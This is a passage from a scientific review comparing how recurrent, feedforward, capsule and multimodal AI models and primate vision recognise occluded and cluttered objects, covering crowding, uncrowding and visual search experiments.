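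They then added recurrent connections to AlexNet's seventh layer, based on the Hopfield network, a design from 1982 that stores patterns and settles into the nearest one. In a simplified version, two objects have the patterns A = (1, 1, 1, 1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1) over four features. The weights are W = AAᵀ + BBᵀ, and at each step

h ← clip(W · h),

where clip limits every value to the range from −1 to 1. If something hides the last two features of A, the starting state is (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying by W gives (2, 2, 2, 2), which clips to (1, 1, 1, 1), the whole of A. Starting from (1, −1, 0, 0) restores B in the same way.

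The recurrent network, which had 4,096 features, reached 57 per cent on the partial objects, significantly better than AlexNet alone. Its errors became more like people's as it ran, and feeding it a mask after two steps cut its accuracy to 37 per cent. The comparison favoured the recurrent network because its weights came from the whole versions of the objects, so it had already stored the patterns it needed to complete. Tang and colleagues also pointed out that a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps can be unfolded into a feedforward network with one layer per step.

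Rajaei and colleagues compared AlexNet with a recurrent version of ResNet on pictures of cars, motorcycles, deer and camels. They trained a classifier on two of three levels of occlusion and tested it on the third. Both networks matched people's accuracy on whole objects. On occluded objects, only the recurrent network did so, and only its representations correlated significantly with people's MEG signals. But the recurrent network becomes an extremely deep feedforward network when unfolded over time, and the team acknowledged that much deeper CNNs might do better than AlexNet.

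### Late responses in IT

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for recurrence in monkeys without deciding beforehand which images would need it. They tested monkeys, people and AlexNet on 1,320 images, some with occlusion or missing parts and others with clutter or unusual poses. From these they picked 266 "challenge" images, which the primates solved easily and AlexNet did not, and 149 control images that both solved.

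Researchers recorded from 424 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques and trained decoders on the activity in each 10-millisecond window. For each image, they noted when the decoder became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. IT neurons started responding to both kinds at almost the same time, so late-arriving signals did not cause the delay. The first responses to challenge images were not yet enough to identify the object.

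AlexNet-style CNNs predicted about 50 per cent of the variance in the first IT responses but less than 20 per cent between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when many of the challenge images became decodable. This is good evidence that later IT responses involve processing that such networks lack. It is weaker evidence about occlusion, because Kar and colleagues chose the images based on AlexNet's failures and saw no single property that set them apart. Very deep CNNs and shallower recurrent ones both predicted the late responses better, which Kar and colleagues took to mean that extra layers and extra time steps can do the same job.

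### Depth instead of recurrence

Kang and colleagues tested that equivalence for occlusion. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to feedforward networks, which had not been trained on occluded images, had only a few layers, or differed in other ways from the recurrent networks they were compared with. They therefore tuned the training settings separately for each of 23 architectures, then trained them all on the same occluded images.

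Each image showed two items of clothing, chosen from T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots, one lying over the other at random angles. The front item covered 50 to 75 per cent of the rear one, and the network had to identify both. The training set had 50,000 such images.

Among networks with the same number of layers, the recurrent ones did better. Their advantage came from running for several time steps, since a recurrent network that ran for only one did worse than all the feedforward networks. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers beat most of the recurrent networks and came close to the best, which ran for ten steps.

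The best predictor of success was what Kang and colleagues call computational depth, the largest number of times that a signal passes through a set of weights and a nonlinearity on its way to the output:

depth = layers + recurrent iterations.

In a five-layer recurrent network run for five time steps, a signal can pass through all five layers and through a sideways connection at each step after the first. Its depth is therefore 5 + 4 = 9, the same as a nine-layer feedforward network. Accuracy rose with depth, levelling off above about eight, and correlated only weakly with the number of weights.

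Recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step, so the team also built a deep feedforward network in which some layers shared weights. It did slightly worse than the ordinary deep network. Repeating one computation therefore gives no special advantage in recognising occluded objects, but recurrent networks did far better than feedforward networks with the same number of weights. A brain with limited room for wiring could benefit from this, even if a deeper feedforward system would be just as accurate.

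A comparison with people supports the same conclusion. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) showed 218 people pictures for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among eight categories. The pictures came in 16 altered versions, with black blobs over the object, deleted parts, a cover with holes, cluttered backgrounds or scrambled detail. People chose correctly about 89 per cent of the time, and masking impaired their performance only on the harder versions.

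Fifteen networks did the same task after extra training on unoccluded pictures of the eight categories. VGG16, a feedforward CNN with 110 million weights, was the most accurate, beating the others by about 10 per cent on average. Recurrence made no significant difference to accuracy once the team accounted for network size. Larger networks also matched people more closely on which alterations were hard. Among the recurrent networks, however, the larger ones were worse at matching people's confusions between categories.

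Maniquet and colleagues identify size as the decisive factor, whereas Kang and colleagues identify depth. VGG16 has both many layers and many weights, so its success fits either explanation. Kang and colleagues varied depth and the number of weights more independently, which makes depth the better-supported explanation. Both studies weaken the claim that a network needs recurrence to recognise occluded objects, but neither shows that the brain recognises them without it.

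### Explaining away the occluder

A viewer who knows what is in front can allow for what it hides. Suppose a picture shows part of an object that is equally likely to be a boot or a bag, and no heel is visible. A bag never shows a heel, so the probability of seeing none is 1. An unhidden boot lacks a visible heel only rarely, say with probability 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the object is a boot is

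0.05 / (0.05 + 1) ≈ 5 per cent.

Now suppose that an occluder covers the spot where the heel would be. A boot then shows no heel with probability 0.9, and the probability of a boot becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47 per cent.

The occluder accounts for the missing heel, so not seeing a heel is hardly evidence against a boot. Statisticians call this explaining away, because one cause of an observation reduces the need for another. If a visible strip of laces is three times as likely on a boot as on a bag, it raises the probability of a boot to 2.7 / (2.7 + 1), or 73 per cent. Without allowing for the occluder, the same laces would raise it only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 1), or 13 per cent. This may also explain why people in Tang and colleagues' experiment did better when a visible cover hid parts of the object than when those parts had vanished.

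Kang and colleagues tested for explaining away, in which recognising the front item helps a network recognise the one behind it. They trained each network design twice, once to name both items and once to name only the rear one. Almost all the recurrent networks that named the front item first and the rear item one step later were better at naming the rear item than networks trained on it alone. Feedforward networks that named both at once were slightly worse at it. Naming the rear item first did not help with the front one, which is fully visible, so there is nothing to explain away.

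To check that information about the occluder was responsible, the team replaced the recurrent network's internal state between its two steps. The replacement state came from a picture with the same rear item but a different front item, or the same front item at a different angle. Accuracy dropped for the rear item but barely changed for the front item. The effect was largest in the lower layers.

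Recurrence is a convenient way to recognise the front item before the rear one, but feedforward networks can do it too. The team built feedforward networks that named the front item at an intermediate layer and the rear item one layer later. These did better than networks that named the items in the opposite order, with the rear item read out at the same depth in both. The order of the two tasks matters more than the kind of connection. Naming the front item first also helped CORnet-R, a recurrent model of the ventral stream, on realistic pictures of 3D objects in rooms, though the advantage shrank as the network ran for more steps.

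Testing people was harder, because nobody can stop a person from noticing the occluder. In each trial of the team's online experiment, participants therefore saw a single object, then a picture of one object partly covering another, and had to name the rear one. They were right 76.5 per cent of the time when the first object was the occluder, compared with 72.5 per cent when it was a random object, and they answered about 40 milliseconds sooner. The benefit held at low, medium and high levels of occlusion.

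Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the attention and quality checks, and the gain of 4 points is modest. Participants had to name the object they had not been shown first, so priming, which makes people more likely to report an object they have seen, would have pushed them towards the wrong answer. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people use knowledge of the occluder, but it cannot show whether recurrent connections make this possible.

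### Making networks cope with occlusion

The simplest remedy is to train on occluded images. A common version, called cutout, blanks a random square in each training picture. In a separate test by Kang and colleagues, classifiers trained on whole objects lost about 20 per cent of their accuracy on occluded ones. Classifiers trained only on heavily occluded objects did better on whole objects than on heavily occluded ones. Training on occluded objects changed the networks' responses to such objects, mostly in the higher layers, and left their responses to whole objects almost the same. Retraining only the top layers of an existing network may therefore be enough.

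Another approach is to judge an object part by part and allow any part to be hidden. Kortylewski and colleagues did this in 2020 with compositional networks, which replace a CNN's final classifier with a model of how features are arranged in each category. In simplified form, the score for a category is

score = Πₚ max(objectₚ, occluderₚ),

where objectₚ says how well the features at position p fit the category and occluderₚ is a fixed score for "something is in the way". Take an object with fits of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.001 at three positions, the last of them covered. A plain product gives 0.00064, and a wrong category with fits of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 wins with 0.012. With an occluder score of 0.1, the right category rises to 0.064 and the wrong one stays at 0.012. Compositional networks beat standard CNNs on occluded objects by a wide margin, even when they had seen none in training, and they could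 also indicate where the occluder was.

Vision transformers tolerate missing patches unusually well. Naseer and colleagues reported in 2021 that some kept up to 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after losing a random 80 per cent of each image. A likely reason is that a transformer can give empty patches little weight, whereas a CNN's filters respond to the false edges of a blank square. Some self-supervised methods train transformers to reconstruct pictures with three-quarters of the patches missing. But blank patches are an easy kind of occlusion, because a real occluder has features of its own that can mislead a network, like the digit fragments used by Spoerer and colleagues.

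Kang and colleagues built a network, Recon-Net, to restore the hidden part of an object. It receives the occluded picture and a picture of the occluder, and refines its guess about the rear object over five steps. A classifier that had never been trained on occluded images could then name the restored objects almost as accurately as one that had. The method worked poorly when the rear object was also rotated and shifted, unless separate networks first reversed those changes. Restoring an object is evidently harder than naming it. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review, describes a similar difference in later versions of the neocognitron. An added layer that suppressed the occluder's contours was enough for recognition, but filling in the hidden parts required feedback.

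The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Pothiraj and colleagues (2025) tested four large models that handle both pictures and text, including GPT-4o, by asking them to count objects arranged in a regular pattern that continued behind a cover. People made very few errors. The models often miscounted even when the whole pattern was visible, and did worse when part of it was covered. All four have since had stronger successors, and the task requires counting as well as completing the pattern, so the results give only a rough idea of how well such models recognise a single hidden object.

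## How do networks and animals recognise objects in clutter?

Clutter makes recognition harder for both people and networks. People overcome much of this difficulty by moving their eyes and grouping similar items. A standard CNN does neither, and in most tests extra items near a target lower its accuracy. Other gaps between networks and people have narrowed. Deeper networks depend less on the background than shallower ones, and by mid-2026 the best multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, could find a letter among 32 as accurately as people.

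### Crowding in human vision

A person looking at the middle of a page can often name a single letter printed off to one side. If other letters stand close to it, the same letter becomes an unreadable jumble, although nothing covers it. This is crowding, and the neighbouring items are flankers. In 1970 the vision researcher Herman Bouma described how far the effect reaches. His rule is roughly

critical spacing = 0.5 × eccentricity,

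where eccentricity is the target's distance from the centre of gaze. Flankers closer than the critical spacing interfere. At 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, that means flankers within about 5 degrees. At 2 degrees, it means only those within about 1 degree.

Blur is not the main cause of crowding, because large letters crowd one another as much as small ones at the same spacing. Similarity matters a great deal. According to *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi, 2019), black letters crowd a black letter much more strongly than white letters do.

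Eye movements can overcome crowding because they change an object's eccentricity. Suppose a mug is 10 degrees from the centre of gaze and a fork lies 3 degrees from the mug, well inside the 5-degree window. If the eyes move until the mug is 2 degrees from the centre, the window shrinks to 1 degree and the fork no longer interferes. A person can therefore recognise everything on a crowded desk, but only a few items at a time. Experiments on crowding usually show the display too briefly for the eyes to move.

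### How IT neurons respond to several objects

Neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex have such large receptive fields that several objects often fall inside one of them. A neuron might respond with 10 to a target alone and 2 to a distractor alone. Its response to both together would be (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 if it averages the two responses, or 10 if it takes the maximum. With three such distractors, the average falls to (10 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 4, while the maximum is still 10.

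If the neuron's response is the maximum of its responses to the individual objects, a later area could detect the target by checking whether this one neuron responds above 8, however many weak distractors there are. HMAX uses maximum pooling for this reason. If the neuron averages instead, a single distractor makes the check fail, and a response of 6 could also come from one object that drives the neuron moderately well.

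Recognition is still possible under averaging if it uses many neurons. When every neuron averages, a weighted sum over the population gives the average of the scores each object would get alone. If a face scores 8 on a "face" readout and other objects score 0, a face beside one other object scores 4, which may still be enough to detect it. With eight objects in total, the score falls to 1, and noise in the neurons can easily hide it. Averaging therefore allows recognition among a few objects, and performance declines gradually as more appear. DiCarlo's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare also present averaging as useful for representing several objects at once.

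Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo, in *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* (2005), tested which rule IT neurons follow when several objects appear together. They recorded from 104 neurons in three monkeys, and 79 responded to the test objects. The objects were 2 degrees wide and appeared alone, in pairs or in threes on a plain grey screen for 100 milliseconds. They plotted each response to several objects against the sum of the responses to the same objects alone. If neurons average their responses to the single objects, the slope should be 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets, and the measured slopes were close to these values.

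Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, later made the same measurement in VGG-16:

| | Slope for two objects | Slope for three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pure averaging | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| IT neurons | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Trained VGG-16, a late layer | 0.60 | 0.42 |

VGG-16 came close to averaging even though its pooling layers take the maximum. An untrained VGG-16 had a slope of exactly 0.5, which corresponds to averaging, but only because its units responded almost identically to every image. A unit that responds with 5 to every image also responds with 5 to any pair, which equals the average of its responses to the two objects. The trained network is the better match because its units distinguish between objects.

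In the 34 most selective IT neurons, averaging explained a median of 63 per cent of the explainable variance in responses to pairs. A line with a freely chosen slope and intercept explained only slightly more, 67 per cent. Some objects that had no significant effect on a neuron by themselves still sharply reduced its response to a preferred object. Zoccolan and colleagues also found that shifts of the monkeys' attention between the objects could not explain the results. If attention had shifted, the neuron should have responded on each showing as it did to one object or the other, with the average appearing only over many showings.

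Some parts of IT come closer to the maximum rule. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from regions where most neurons prefer faces or most prefer bodies. Depending on the objects' categories, positions and contrast, neurons there either averaged or responded as if only one object were present. Divisive normalisation can explain both patterns if a neuron's neighbours set the divisor. In a simplified form,

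R = (n_A · R_A + n_B · R_B) / (n_A + n_B),

where R_A and R_B are the neuron's responses to each object alone and n_A and n_B are how strongly each object drives its neighbours. If both objects drive the neighbours equally, the example neuron gives 6. If the neighbours all prefer faces, a face might drive them at 1 and a chair at 0.1. The response to both is then (10 + 0.2) / 1.1, or about 9.3. Neurons in a face region could thus signal a face among furniture almost perfectly, but a second face would drive the neighbours too and bring back averaging. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* notes that several earlier studies in monkeys supported a weighted average, and names Bao and Tsao's as the only exception.

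### Crowding in networks

Pooling combines signals from neighbouring places, so a CNN should suffer from crowding too. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small CNNs to recognise the handwritten digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, then placed other digits or characters beside them as flankers. Accuracy fell as the flankers came closer, and two flankers reduced it at least as much as one. Pooling in early layers made crowding worse. Flankers that resembled the targets generally interfered more, but printed letters interfered most, probably because they had about twice as many bright pixels as the handwritten characters and so activated more filters.

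Adding flankers to the training images helped networks only with the arrangements they had seen. After training with an odd digit 120 pixels away on each side of the target, the networks recognised flanked digits better than isolated ones. With the flankers 240 pixels away, they recognised flanked digits less accurately than isolated ones. Covering every possible arrangement in training would be impractical.

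Volokitin and colleagues also tested a network with a built-in centre of gaze. It receives 11 square crops of the picture, all centred on the same point. The smallest is 60 pixels wide and each is √2 times wider than the last, so the largest covers all 1,920 pixels. The software resizes every crop to 60×60 pixels, so fine detail survives only near the centre. After training on isolated digits, this network, unlike the ordinary CNN, could recognise a digit pasted into a photograph of a place, but only when the digit was near the centre and the software did not equalise contrast across the crops. Such a network would need a way to choose where to look, but it would not have to learn every kind of clutter.

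Lonnqvist and colleagues compared crowding in CNNs with crowding in humans. They trained networks on eight letters, each placed 56 pixels from the centre of a 224-pixel image, and added flankers 25 to 45 pixels from the letter only in the test. Bouma's rule predicts no interference beyond about 28 pixels. A small CNN similar to AlexNet recognised 97 per cent of isolated letters but at most 35 per cent with a single flanker. Extrapolating its results suggested that crowding would stop only at 218 pixels, almost the width of the image. DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers, was much more accurate with one flanker, but two flankers still interfered at the widest spacing.

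| | People | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Flankers of the opposite brightness | Interfere less | No consistent difference |
| Flanker on the outer side of the target | Interferes more than an inner one | Interferes less than an inner one |
| Flankers in line with the centre of gaze | Interfere more than those at right angles to that line | The same, but weaker |
| Lower half of the image | Less crowding | More crowding in most tests |
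| Wrong answers | Often name the flanker | Name the flanker hardly more often than any other letter |

The training photographs partly explain why accuracy differed between the upper and lower halves. DenseNet-121 was equally accurate in both halves after training with the background scenes turned upside down.

These networks had never seen two letters together, whereas people have read crowded pages for years, so it is unfair to compare the amount of crowding. The differences in the pattern of crowding are more informative, especially the lack of any effect of brightness, because a system that used brightness to separate the target from its flankers should have benefited from it.

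### Uncrowding

Extra flankers can also help people. Mauro Manassi and colleagues showed people two vertical bars, one above the other, with a small sideways offset between them, and asked which way the offset went. A square around the bars made this much harder. Adding more squares on both sides, to make a row of seven, brought performance almost back to its original level. When stars replaced some of the squares, the task became hard again. This recovery is called uncrowding, and Bouma's rule does not predict it. Flankers as far as 8.5 degrees away affected a target about 0.06 degrees in size. Uncrowding probably happens because people see the row of squares as one group and the bars as separate.

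In *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing* (2020), Doerig, Bornet and colleagues looked for uncrowding in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the version of ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained to favour shape over texture. They trained a small classifier on each layer's activity to report the direction of the offset, using pictures in which the bars and flankers did not overlap. They then tested 72 arrangements with flankers around the bars, 6,400 times each.

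All three networks showed crowding, and none showed uncrowding. Adding more shapes of the same kind never brought AlexNet back towards its performance with the bars alone, and the arrangement of the shapes made no difference. When the team covered small parts of each picture with noise, generally only noise close to the bars affected the answer. Training for shape evidently does not make a CNN use the arrangement of a whole row. Doerig and colleagues attribute this to the feedforward architecture, since pooling can only mix more flanker signals into the target's. They did not test vision transformers, in which distant patches exchange information directly.

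*Shrinking Bouma's window* (2021) used a genetic algorithm to generate its displays by repeatedly altering them and keeping the best ones. This addresses the possible objection that researchers chose displays on which they expected CNNs to fail. AlexNet still did not reproduce the way some arrangements shrink the range of crowding in people. *Beyond Bouma's window* (2019) compared many kinds of crowding model and found that only LAMINART, which has a stage that groups elements, consistently produced uncrowding.

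Capsule networks, Hinton's alternative to pooling, also group elements by linking parts that predict the same larger object. In *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (2020), Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues trained ten such networks on greyscale pictures that showed either the offset bars or a group of identical shapes, never both. In the test, the bars appeared inside the shapes. One shape impaired performance, five identical shapes restored it, and alternating shapes usually did not.

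Reconstructions of the image from the capsules' activity suggested why a row of identical shapes interfered less with the bars than a single flanker did. With a single flanker, the same capsule represented the flanker and the bars, which corrupted both. With a row of identical shapes, one capsule represented the row and another the bars. A few alternating rows wrongly produced uncrowding, apparently because the network confused two shapes, such as stars and diamonds, and so treated the row as uniform.

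The team then replaced the capsule layers with an ordinary fully connected layer, either alone or with lateral or top-down recurrent connections, and kept the number of units and the training the same. None of these networks showed uncrowding. Extra depth can replace recurrence in recognising occluded objects, but here recurrence did not produce uncrowding without a grouping mechanism.

People also need time to uncrowd. The same team showed the bars between two lines or two drawings of box-like solids for 20 to 640 milliseconds. The solids caused crowding in displays of up to about 100 milliseconds and gradually less in longer ones, while the lines caused crowding at every duration. In the capsule networks, more rounds of agreement likewise reduced errors only for the solids.

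The capsule networks had been trained to recognise groups of identical shapes as categories, so they had already learned the grouping they needed. Agreement between capsules also takes too much computation for training on ImageNet. The experiments therefore show that one mechanism can produce uncrowding, but not that it works for photographs. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* argues that researchers should reject any model that doesn't show both crowding and uncrowding. That is reasonable for a model of human vision as a whole, but a CNN that fails this test could still be a good model of the first 100 milliseconds, before uncrowding occurs in people.

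### Tracing a line among distractors

Following one cable through a tangle requires grouping along a path. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) tests this with a task called Pathfinder. Each image is 150 pixels wide and contains two long curved paths made of short dashes, several shorter distractor paths and two white circles. The network must decide whether the circles lie on the same path. It cannot tell from local detail, because both circles always sit at the end of some path. Linsley and colleagues made a million images for each of three path lengths (6, 9 and 14 dashes).

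V1 has many horizontal connections, which link neurons with separate receptive fields. In computer models, these connections let neurons that respond to aligned edges strengthen one another's responses and suppress responses to stray edges. Linsley and colleagues built a recurrent layer on this principle. At every time step, each unit receives inhibition and then excitation from units up to seven positions away. The filter for these connections has 15 × 15 × 25 × 25 = 140,625 weights, and a symmetry rule nearly halves the number to learn.

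One such recurrent layer matched or beat every feedforward network in the study, including some with orders of magnitude more weights, and its accuracy hardly fell as the paths grew longer. A recurrent layer can extend a group by one stretch at each step, and this one needed 4 steps for paths of 6 dashes, 6 for 9 dashes and 8 for 14. People also take longer to decide when the circles are further apart along a curve. After training on natural scenes, the layer's connections came to resemble the horizontal ones in visual cortex, but only coarsely.

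Pathfinder later became a standard test for networks that read long sequences. As *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes, the network receives a 32×32 image as a row of 1,024 pixels or, in a harder version called Path-X, a 128×128 image as 16,384 pixels. Earlier models did no better than chance on Path-X. S4, a design that carries a running summary from one pixel to the next, solved it in 2021. However, reading an image row by row has little in common with how people trace a line.

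### Separating an object from its background

Figure-ground separation means working out which parts of an image belong to an object and which lie behind it. This involves feedback in the cortex. Neurons in early visual areas respond more strongly to a figure than to its surroundings, and showing a mask after the picture disrupts this difference in V1. Newly hatched chicks can separate an object from its background even when they have always seen the two together.

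In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) asked whether a feedforward network needs a special step to recognise objects in clutter. They pasted objects from 27 categories onto a white background, a typical scene or an unlikely one. They analysed the answers of 38 people, who saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, followed by a mask. They also tested ResNets with 6 to 152 layers.

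People recognised objects best on a white background, less well in typical scenes and worst in unlikely ones. The networks also did worst in unlikely scenes, but they were at least as accurate in typical scenes as on white. ResNet-6 was even more accurate in typical scenes than on white, so it must have used the scene as evidence about the object. Unlikely scenes reduced accuracy less in deeper networks, and the background made little difference to the deepest ones.

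Three further tests support the same account. Adding noise to an unlikely background improved accuracy, so the background had been misleading the networks. Covering patches of the background changed the answers of deep networks less than those of shallow ones. Training on objects already cut out from their scenes sped up learning in shallow networks much more than in deeper ones. Seijdel and colleagues conclude that networks can select an object's features through depth alone, without a separate segmentation step. CORnet-S, the recurrent model of the ventral stream, performed like a deeper ResNet, which fits the idea that the brain could make the same selection through recurrence.

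The comparison with people is loose because the networks saw larger, centred objects, while people saw smaller ones in any of nine places. In a pilot with large, centred objects, people did equally well on typical and unlikely scenes. This suggests that people rely on context mainly when the object is hard to see.

A background is useful evidence as long as the world resembles the training images. Suppose an object's features make a car four times as likely as a boat, a road makes a car nine times as likely, and water makes a boat nine times as likely. If the network treats the features and the background as independent evidence, the odds for a car on a road are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1. For a car on a ferry ramp surrounded by water, they are 4 to 9, so the network would answer "boat" with a probability of 69 per cent. Giving more weight to the object's features would correct this mistake, but it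 would also make the network somewhat less accurate on blurred or tiny cars on ordinary roads.

Jacob and colleagues measured how much unlikely scenes reduce VGG-16's accuracy, using pictures from experiments on people. The network gave a high probability to a hatchet in a forest but a low one to a hatchet in a supermarket. Across all the pictures, an unlikely scene cut its accuracy by 27 percentage points, or by 20 points if any of its five best guesses counted. People's accuracy fell less, by 14 and 13 points in two studies. VGG-16 has only 16 layers, and Seijdel and colleagues' results suggest that a much deeper network would lose less accuracy.

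### Search and counting in multimodal models

A red letter among black ones seems to pop out, however many black ones there are. Finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts takes people longer with each added letter, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target. Psychologists call this conjunction search. It is also hard for networks, which have to keep track of which colour goes with which shape.

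In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people and three small multimodal models the same pictures of 4 to 256 items and asked whether each contained a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in the 3D version. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, and Gemma 3. They made errors on fewer than 5 per cent of trials when colour alone identified the target, but on 40 to 50 per cent, close to guessing, when large displays contained several kinds of distractor.

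The kinds of search that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Across 18 combinations of condition and display, the rank correlation between their error rates was 0.82. But people were slower and more accurate when the target was absent, whereas the models often defaulted to one answer. When the distractors differed only in surface texture, the models almost never reported an absent target, but they missed about half of the targets present in displays of 256 items. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) notes that simpler models often answer "false" by default, which makes them look accurate whenever the target is absent.

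Larger models have mostly closed the gap in accuracy on smaller displays. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested how well six model configurations could find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right on 50 per cent of trials and o4-mini on 54 per cent, which is about chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both right on 98 per cent, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. Neither of these two models missed the target when the letters were blurred until they were only a few pixels wide.

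The models still reach this accuracy differently from people. People needed an extra 9.2 milliseconds per letter when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent, because ruling out a target means checking more of the display. Wick measured the models' effort by counting the tokens, or pieces of text, they produced before answering. GPT-5.5 used 5.0 extra tokens per letter when the target was present and only 2.9 when it was absent. Claude Opus 4.8 produced about five tokens in total on a typical trial, so it evidently found the target without a long written search. Token counts are a rougher measure than reaction times because they also reflect how training shapes a model's style of reasoning.

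Claude Opus 4.8 still had trouble with a test that used tilted and vertical bars. People quickly spot one tilted bar among vertical ones, so they should also find it easy to confirm that there is none. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on only 51 of 100 such trials and often reported a tilted bar that was not there. In the reverse task, confirming that there was no vertical bar among tilted ones, it was right on 96 of 100. GPT-5.5 made no errors on either task but used many more tokens to confirm that there was no tilted bar. The question was also worded differently in the two tasks, so the models may have reacted partly to the wording.

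Newer models have also improved at counting, at least for small numbers, which GPT-4o and other models often got wrong in 2025. Wick asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to count one to four Ts among as many as 32 letters. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the exact count on 96.7 per cent of trials and GPT-5.5 on 99.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand tokens per trial on the most crowded displays. Nobody ran the same test on people, and results for up to four targets are weak evidence of how well the models count larger numbers.
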